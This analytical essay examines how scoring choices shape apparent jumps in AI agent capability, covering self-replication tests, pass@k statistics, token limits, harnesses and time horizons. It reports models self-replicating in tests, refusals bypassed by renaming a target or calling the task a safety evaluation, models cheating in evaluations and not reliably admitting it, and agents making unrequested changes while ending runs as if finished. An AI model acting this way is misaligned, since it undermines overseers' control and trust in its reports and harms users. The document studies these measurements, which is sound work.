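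Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because those models lacked technical knowledge, which a good harness can supply. If they are right, some low scores in those tests reflected the harness more than the model's ability to reason.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported self-replication tests at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion parameters completed one of the steps, getting a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, on 8 of 9 hardware types. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate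 without access to data centres*.

Like Opus 4.5 in November 2025, these small models can do much of the work but seldom finish. A whole-task score near zero would therefore be poor evidence that they are far from success. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. However, Palisade's Opus results show that whole-task success does not always rise steadily and can lag a general trend, then overtake it within three months.

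### How much of the jump came from scoring?

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the share of runs that got as far as starting the copy rose by 59 percentage points, but the whole-task score, which gives no partial credit, rose by only about 10. Most of that progress did not show up in the whole-task score until Opus 4.6 could also get the copy to answer.

The success rate for getting an answer rose from 23% with Opus 4.5 to 85% with Opus 4.6 (95% intervals 11–42% and 70–94%), the largest change of any step. If Opus 4.5 had got an answer as often as Opus 4.6, it would have completed the task in 60% of runs instead of 16%, so this step accounts for about two thirds of the jump between the two models.

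But the same improvement would have raised whole-task success much less for a model that rarely reached the final step. For an agent that copied weights and started copies only as often as Opus 4, raising final-step success from 23% to 85% would have increased whole-task success from about 3% to 9%. The same improvement adds 44 points in one case and 7 in the other because all-or-nothing scoring multiplies the steps' success rates together.

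Fatal errors at the final step had to become about nine times rarer, and no rescoring of the whole task removes that change. This doesn't prove that a single ability appeared abruptly, because getting an answer is an all-or-nothing milestone that may involve many smaller actions, each of which could have improved gradually. Palisade has published its transcripts, so a researcher could read the 20 runs in which Opus 4.5 started the copy but got no answer. If the same obstacle stopped most of them, Opus 4.6 probably learned to overcome it. If they failed for many different reasons, a general improvement in reliability is the better explanation.

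The scoring method explains less of the GPT jump. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero, and GPT-5.1 reached a slightly smaller share of the milestones than GPT-5, so there was no steady progress behind the two zeros. The success rate rose to 33% because, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the models became much better at copying the weights and starting the copy.

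## How does allowing several attempts change the picture?

The self-replication scores of 6%, 16% and 81% for three versions of Claude Opus are success rates for single runs. If Palisade's researchers had counted an agent as successful when any one of ten runs worked, the rise would have started with the oldest model, whereas if they had required all ten to work, it would barely have started with the newest.

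### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability that all k succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ.

To find the single-run success rate p that gives the agent an even chance of passing, we set each formula equal to one half. For pass@k, p = 1 − 2^(−1/k), or about 0.7/k when k is large. For pass^k, p = 2^(−1/k), or about 1 − 0.7/k when k is large. With ten runs, the agent needs a single-run success rate of only 6.7% under pass@k but 93.3% under pass^k.

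| Model | One run | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 6% | 44% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 16% | 83% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 81% | 100% | 12% |

Under pass@10, the first model already had a nearly even chance of success, and the largest gain came with Opus 4.5. Under pass^10, there was no visible improvement until February 2026. These figures are rough because a small error in p changes them a lot. Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, so its pass@10 could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 86%.

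### Retries make the rise steeper as well as earlier

Requiring ten successes in a row has the same effect as making the task ten times as long. The success rate rises later, but raising it from 10% to 90% still requires a 22-fold fall in the error rate.

An agent's pass@10 rises from 10% to 90% as its single-run success rate rises from 1.0% to 20.6%. If the agent has a steady error rate, this increase requires less than a threefold fall in errors. The same increase in pass@100 requires less than a twofold fall. The next table shows results for an agent whose error rate halves with each generation.

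| Generation | One run | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | 32% | 98% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% | 6% |
| 6 | 87% | 100% | 24% |

Between the first and second generations, the single-run score rises from 1% to 10%. Pass@10 rises by 55 percentage points, whereas one halving can raise the single-run score by at most 25. A tester who allows retries can therefore see a large jump when the single-run score has only begun to rise.

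Retries don't help if one obstacle stops the agent every time, because p is then zero.

### Estimating the two measures from real runs

Chen and colleagues' method of considering every way to pick k of the recorded runs leads to a general formula for each measure. Suppose c of n runs succeeded, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The unbiased estimates are therefore:

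- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Either count is zero when there are too few runs of that kind to choose from. For the three Opus models, these formulas give a pass@10 of 48%, 87% and 100%, and a pass^10 of 0%, 0% and 8%. The earlier table used the measured success rate as p, a shortcut that on average makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the error in pass^k arises because the curve pᵏ bends upward, so a measured rate that is too high raises the estimate more than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

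The unbiased estimate of pass^k also has a drawback, which is that it is zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs of a task, its estimated pass^20 is zero, the same as for an agent that never succeeds, while the shortcut gives 36%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut for this reason, so its pass^20 figures are somewhat high.

### Why a suite follows a different curve

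Retries help less on a suite of tasks than on a single task with the same average success rate, because tasks differ in p, the chance that one run succeeds. Suppose a suite's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average single-run score is 50%. On one task with p = 50%, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.1%. Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k runs all fail, over the whole suite gives 1/(k + 1), so 9% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten runs and 1% after a hundred. The agent quickly solves the easy tasks, and most of the remaining tasks have success rates below about 1/k.

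*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain why average success across a suite of tasks approaches 100% more slowly than expected from success on a single task. Two earlier studies had given models many attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. In both, the suite's average success followed a power law: −ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants. When few tasks remain unsolved, the left-hand side is close to the share unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. On a single problem, the chance of failure should fall much faster, at an exponential rate, because every *additional* attempt should shrink it by the same factor.

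Schaeffer and colleagues plotted 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts individually, and each followed the exponential curve. They then proved that the power law comes from the hardest tasks. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0, the suite follows a power law with exponent b, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. A smaller b means more very hard tasks and slower progress. Making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many tasks unsolved when b = 1, but half as many when b = 0.3.

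One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow the power law. It complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed attempts, so it had no tail of very hard prompts, and its failures disappeared faster than any power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such tails are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a range of difficulty. If so, the slow gains from retries on a benchmark partly reflect how its designers chose the tasks, and on a single dangerous task, retries could have a much more abrupt effect.

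### Predicting what thousands of attempts would achieve

A model with millions of users may get far more attempts at a task than any tester can run. The unbiased estimate works only when k is no larger than the number of recorded runs, so the success rate at larger k has to be forecast.

The effect of more attempts is hard to predict for tasks that an agent has never completed. Suppose an agent fails all 20 runs of a task. Its true success rate could be 3%, in which case it would fail all 20 runs 54% of the time and have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. But the true rate could also be 0.01%, which would make the chance of a success in 100 runs only 1%.

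The most common forecasting method plots the suite's pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out several flaws in this method. The fitting method assumes that the points on the line are independent, but they all come from the same runs. The power law that the line represents may also appear only at values of k larger than the tester has observed. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

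Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated how success rates are distributed across the tasks, and calculated pass@k from that distribution. On artificial data with a known answer, their estimate of the exponent b had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method. But they sorted the measured rates into bins, which exaggerated the number of very hard tasks. Kazdan and colleagues found that predictions based on this method were consistently too low at large k, which in a safety test would make a model seem less dangerous than it is.

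Kazdan and colleagues corrected this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, directly to the number of successes and failures on each task. They also ran the hardest tasks more often. At large k, tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k) are the most informative, since the agent will almost certainly solve easier ones within k attempts. They compared the forecasts with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. Their forecasts were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets.

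This method has limits for agents. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers also couldn't check forecasts for success rates below about 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on single answers, not on agent runs that take hours, for which even 20 attempts may be expensive.

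### When the measures disagree about real agents

*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a set of business tasks called Thinkingbox, in which an agent handles requests for invented companies, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. A second language model plays the customer or employee, and the grader compares the company's final records with the one correct result. The table shows results for 20 runs of each task. The last column counts only tasks that the model completed in all 20 runs, so it avoids the upward bias of the shortcut.

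| Model | One run | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 94% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of tasks completed on every attempt nearly tripled, while the share completed at least once fell by 16 percentage points and the single-run score fell slightly. Depending on the metric, a tester could report a large gain, a large decline or a small decline from the same runs.

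GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, have almost the same single-run score. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), the highest share of the 18 models tested. The share it solved on all 20 attempts (pass^20) was 18% by the shortcut and 13% by the strict count. Kimi-K3 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 408 of the 507 tasks, compared with 129 for Astra, so retries can raise its success rate much more than Astra's.

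*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) found a similar contrast on a test of banking work. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol each had eight runs at each of 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee. Grok succeeded in 36.5% of runs and Sol in 42.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok completed 22 tasks at least once but none in all eight runs. Sol completed only 14 at least once, but completed five of them in all eight runs.

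### What pass@k takes for granted

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the successful run and the failed ones do little harm. Office work often meets neither condition. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of those runs, the agent changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally, as if it had finished the job. Without the grader's hidden copy of the correct records, an employer could easily mistake such a run for a success. In 43% of the failed runs, the grader found changes nobody had asked for.

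Some failures cost money. On one of Rupawalla's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid two suppliers by a total of $21,320 in five of eight runs. A later run with the correct payments would not have recovered that money.

When successes are rare, even a good checker's mistakes can greatly reduce the value of retries. Suppose a checker accepts every successful run but also wrongly accepts a share f of the failed ones, and a user stops at the first run it accepts. The chance that this run is a real success is p / (p + (1 − p) × f), where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. With p = 1% and f = 5%, it is 17%, however many runs the user allows. With a perfect checker, the user would have a 63% chance of success within 100 runs. By the same formula, an intruder with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and a 5% risk of being locked out for good after each failure, would succeed only 17% of the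 time, even with no other limit on attempts.

Pass@k allows an agent k attempts at every task, but people usually have a fixed budget for all their tasks together. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many problems a model solves with a given total number of attempts. A model that keeps trying each problem until it succeeds can use up the whole budget on a single very hard one. When the power-law exponent is below 1, which Meir and colleagues describe as the common case, the number of problems solved grows more slowly than the budget. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number solved takes four times as many attempts.

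Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try each problem once, set aside the ones solved and then return to the rest. With a large enough supply of problems, the number solved then grows in proportion to the budget. How much the same agent seems to gain from extra attempts therefore depends on whether it is allowed to abandon a hard task. An intruder, for example, can give up on one network only if it would accept another.

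### Does training add abilities or only reliability?

Comparing an agent's score on a single run with its score given many retries can also help explain a jump between two versions of a model. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward when it attempted tasks. If training only makes the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, its single-run score should rise while its score with many retries stays about the same. If the agent gains new abilities, the score with many retries should rise too.

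Earlier studies of mathematical reasoning mostly found the first pattern, in which the trained model was ahead on a single attempt but the original caught up as the number of attempts grew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds for agents that use tools. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction with the tool. The limit on rounds matters because some tasks need several in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to look up who the director is. If T is 1, the agent can't use the first answer to make a second search, no matter how many runs it gets.

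Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, on 200 search questions, then tested it on 100 others that each needed two linked searches. With one run, the trained agent solved 34% of the questions, slightly fewer than the original's 36%. With 64 runs of up to five rounds each, it solved 81%, compared with 77% for the original. The researchers conclude that the training gave the agent new abilities. Neither agent improved with more than two rounds, so the trained agent's advantage did not come from making longer chains of searches.

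The evidence for new abilities is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Failing 64 runs also doesn't prove that the original model could never answer a question, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 more than half the time. The study's analysis suggests that training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies that the original model already used. The evidence of a difference is stronger in the comparison with a third version, which was trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine test questions that the imitator did not, and failed only one that the imitator solved.

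Results on Thinkingbox fit the reliability explanation better. Reinforcement learning on separate tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's single-run score from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks and fell on 126, and that the average chance of succeeding every time also seemed to rise. But they found no clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20. However, the original model had already solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, so the test had little room to reveal new abilities.

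If training mostly turns rare successes into common ones, testers could get early warning by running today's model many times and looking for a single success. The next version might routinely do what this one does once in a hundred runs. But finding no successes would be weaker evidence of safety. Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k describes only the current model and puts no upper limit on what it could do after more training.

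## Which other testing choices create or hide jumps?

Besides the number of attempts, the shape of a chart of agents' progress depends on how often an agent must succeed before a task counts as solved, which models testers plot, how many tokens a run may use, and how testers treat runs in which the agent refuses or cheats.

### Pass marks, records and first completions

Suppose eight models are released at two-month intervals, and their true success rates on one task rise smoothly from 4% to 71%. A tester runs each model on the task ten times. The results below are invented, but they show the kind of chance variation that occurs with ten runs.

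| Model | True success rate | Successes in ten runs | Solved (more than half)? | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0 | no | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 0 | no | 0% |
| 3 | 14% | 2 | no | 20% |
| 4 | 23% | 1 | no | 20% |
| 5 | 34% | 2 | no | 20% |
| 6 | 47% | 6 | yes | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 6 | yes | 60% |
| 8 | 71% | 7 | yes | 70% |

The true rate never rises by more than 13 points from one model to the next. But a tester with a 50% pass mark would report that model 6 suddenly solved the task. A chart of the best score so far would stay at 20% for three models and then jump by 40 points. A tester who announced the first completion would date the breakthrough to model 3, whose true rate was only six points higher than model 2's.

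The date of the first completion depends heavily on luck and the number of runs. With ten runs per model, the first completion has a 34% chance of coming from model 1, 38% from model 2 and 22% from model 3. With 100 runs per model, it would almost certainly come from model 1.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, and AISI had given four of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five runs each with a limit above 10 million. An agent with a 13% chance of finishing on each run would fail all five about half the time, so their failures are weak evidence that the older models couldn't do it.

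Record scores are also biased upwards. If five models each have a 50% success rate and get ten runs, the best of the five scores will average 68%. Records also hide declines. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. AISI fits its trend in cyber abilities only to the most capable models at each date. But leaving out any one model released before Mythos Preview changed the estimated doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one lucky record can't explain that trend.

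Requiring more than one success reduces the effect of luck, but it makes scores rise more steeply as models improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A model's chance of passing this test rises from 10% to 90% as its single-run success rate rises from 11% to 58%. If the error rate is constant throughout a task, it must fall fourfold to produce that rise, compared with 22-fold for the single-run score to rise from 10% to 90%. The paper also reports how often each model solves the tasks within its reach, which restores some of the detail lost by scoring each task as pass or fail.

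### What a row of failures can rule out

If an agent fails all n runs, the highest success rate p that the tester can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. In the self-replication test, GPT-5 failed all 47 runs and GPT-5.1 failed all 85, so their true rates could have been as high as 6.2% and 3.5%. (These bounds are one-sided, so they are slightly lower than the upper ends of the two-sided intervals given earlier for the same runs.)

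The zeros therefore leave the size of the GPT jump very uncertain. If GPT-5.1's true rate was 3.5%, reaching GPT-5.4's 33% took a threefold fall in cumulative hazard, or about 1.6 halvings. If the true rate was one in a million, reaching 33% took a 13-fold fall, or 3.7 halvings. One GPT-5.1 run got as far as starting the copied model, which makes the lowest rates unlikely. A tester needs 299 failures in a row to show that a rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

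Repeating the same tasks also can't remove uncertainty about how an agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate this uncertainty from the variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a tester draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one N times. The variance of the average score is (τ² + v/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and v is the average variance between runs of the same task. Increasing N shrinks only the v/N term.

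If 50 tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average success rate is 7.1 percentage points with one run per task and 4.3 with 20. Adding more runs never brings it below 4.1. In the self-replication test, the GPT and Claude models attacked a single target, so even thousands of failures would have been weak evidence about other machines.

### Sampling until something works

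*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring success rates so low that ordinary tests record them as zero. A model answers the same question repeatedly until it has given r correct answers, usually one or two, or has made about 100,000 attempts. If the r correct answers took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

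Stopping at the first success makes this estimate too high on average, because an early success raises it more than a late one lowers it. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages almost 7 in 1,000. Stopping after a fixed number of successes r, where r is at least 2, and estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts, removes the bias.

Hu and colleagues trained language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models succeeded in around 1 in 100,000 attempts, and success rates rose steadily with model size. On three tasks, the rise closely followed the same kind of formula as exact-match accuracy, with cumulative hazard falling as a power of model size. One of these tasks, naming a film from a string of emojis, was a standard example of an emergent ability.

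The smooth curves let the researchers forecast the largest model's performance. Using only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that it would solve 5.99% of a set of programming problems, and it did. On the emoji task, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%.

Eight other tasks tested whether models could pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed every attempt, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

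Having many steps can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole chain's success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it had more adjustable numbers, and each task had only 20 questions. If the explanation is right, a forecast from small models can be too low even when the tester measures their success rates accurately.

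PassUntil needs tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, and attempts that take very little time. If each run of an agent takes an hour, 100,000 attempts would take more than 11 years of running time.

### Token and time limits

Most testers stop a run after a set number of tokens, turns or hours. AISI found, on both its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a skilled person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's cyber suite, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens.

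A token limit can create a jump because it sets a maximum length for a successful solution. If the limit is 2.5 million tokens and an agent needs 2.8 million for a task, it will always fail. If the next model needs 2.4 million, 14% fewer, the score on that task could rise from zero to 80%, even if both models would succeed 80% of the time without the limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens to solve tasks within their reach on four of six benchmarks, so this could happen in practice.

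In AISI's cyber tests, a low token limit mostly hid progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For the most capable models, raising the limit increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its long-running trend because it makes results comparable over time. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

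A token limit can also hide full completions while partial credit keeps rising. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on AISI's two cyber ranges rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A tester with a 10-million-token limit would have seen each generation of agents complete more steps of The Last Ones, one of the two ranges, but none finish the attack.

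Some tests are less sensitive to the token limit. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on a set of advanced mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the average success rate rose by about 12 percentage points. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points.

Letting a model submit several answers within one run also affects its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against compute and comparing model generations at the same limits.

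### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can matter. An agent plays unfamiliar video games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

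In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. A tester who used that setting and switched harnesses between two releases could therefore report a jump of 80 points without any change in the model.

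But the harness explains less than a third of the rise since March. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, so the largest step in that set-up came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If ARC Prize kept the set-up the same, the models themselves improved very quickly.

The scoring rule may have made the rise steeper. Under the March rules, an agent's score on a level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared and capped at 100%. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%. A steady fall in wasted actions would therefore produce a steep rise in the score. However, ARC Prize observed that once frontier models work out how a game behaves, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. This suggests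 much of the rise came from models working out games they had previously failed.

### Refusals

GPT-5.4 copied a working model to the target in 12 runs of the self-replication test. That is 33% of the 36 runs in which it attempted the task, but 15% of all 82 runs, because it refused in the other 46. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only four of its 40 runs, and it succeeded in 81% of the runs it attempted and 72% of all runs.

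If the next GPT model were no more capable but refused only 10% of the time, its score counting refusals as failures would double from 15% to 30%. Leaving refusals out avoids this false jump only if the model would have done as well in the runs it refused as in the runs it attempted.

Refusals can also depend on details unrelated to ability. Air and colleagues saw more refusals when Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked one particular target, which they attribute to the target's name appearing in the instructions. They then built an alternative with a different name, and also found that calling the task a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get around refusals.

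To estimate what an attacker could achieve, testers should usually leave refusals out, since an attacker can reword a request or retrain a downloadable model to comply. Counting refusals as failures gives a lower score, which better describes what happens when someone makes the request once. Guidelines from ARC Evals (now METR) treat refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs and runs that stopped early because of a wrong token or time limit. Testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. According to the guidelines, nobody had tested whether these categories work in practice, so two careful testers could reach different scores from the same runs.

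### Cheating

Some runs succeed by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In the cyber tests, this included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. A language model checked the record of each run and found cheating attempts by every model tested. The rates on AISI's chart ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the checker can miss cases.

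Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 30 of 100 runs, cheats successfully in 12 and fails in 58. Its score is 42% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure and 34% if the tester discards the runs with cheating. The distortion is larger on tasks that agents can't yet do. If a new model finds a file containing the answer, the score on such a task can go from zero to nearly 100% in one release.

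Cheating probably didn't cause the rise in AISI's published scores. The cheating rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, and they showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI's staff also read the records behind published results and know of no successful cheating in them. But they can't rule out cheating they missed, and the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI says that cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

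### Thresholds in safety policies

A developer's safety policy can make months of gradual change look like a jump on a single day. Staff weigh test scores, expert opinion and forecasts, then decide whether a model has reached a threshold that calls for stronger protections. When they decide this depends on the policy's wording as well as on the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed how their policies treat self-replication. Air and colleagues report that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for models capable of autonomous replication. Version 2.0, in 2024, made this capability a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved self-replication from the tracked capabilities, which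 can determine whether OpenAI releases a model, to a research category. The framework therefore had no release threshold for self-replication when GPT-5.4 scored 33% on the self-replication test.

Both companies do have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not. These two verdicts alone don't show whether the models were far apart or both close to the threshold. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Astra the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the threshold, so an unreleased model could have met it earlier.

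Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended S-1 filing (a document companies submit before selling shares to the public). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

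Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare before the ability arrives. But the date then marks when the company's expectations reached the threshold, which could happen after one surprising result even if the models were improving steadily. If the policy had required an observed speed-up, Anthropic's stated reasons would not have met the threshold that day.

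## Do time horizons make progress smooth enough to forecast?

Every score discussed so far runs from 0% to 100%, and the apparent jumps happen as agents cross the middle of that range. METR's time horizon replaces the percentage with a task length, measured in human working time, which has no upper limit. If progress is steady on that scale, testers can extend the trend to future models.

Ordinary benchmarks make progress hard to forecast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each new benchmark, and researchers can't compare scores on its harder replacement with scores on the old one. In 2025, nobody could forecast how the models of 2027 would score on tests that didn't exist yet. Time horizons put easy and hard tests on a common scale by measuring how long each task takes people.

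### From pass rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's method, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, from picking a shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours).
2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. METR gathered more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked human timings.
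3. Run each agent about eight times on each task, and grade every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

Let p be the agent's chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the agent's 50% horizon and β the steepness of its curve. The logistic curve then says that the odds of success are

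p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

An agent with a one-hour horizon and β = 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so a flatter curve widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

This method still uses pass marks. Some tasks have graded scores, such as the speed of a program, and METR counts a run as a success if it reaches a score based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think the higher figure overstates what recent models can do, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance in half of all runs.

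### The same progress on two tasks and on the time scale

The next table shows eight generations of an imaginary agent whose horizon doubles each time. It assumes the steady-error model, in which an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time.

| 50% time horizon | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 0.002% |
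| 30 minutes | 71% | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 99% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 99.5% | 92% |

A tester who had only the four-hour task would see almost no progress for three generations, then gains of 19, 25 and 21 points over the next three. On the 15-minute task alone, progress would seem to taper off over those later three generations. The time horizon grows by the same factor in every generation.

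Testers can also use the time scale to learn about a long task from shorter ones. If the agent succeeds on 6% of runs at a four-hour task, it would fail all of 20 runs about a quarter of the time. But its results on shorter tasks would show a horizon of about an hour, and two more doublings of that horizon would give it even odds of completing the four-hour task.

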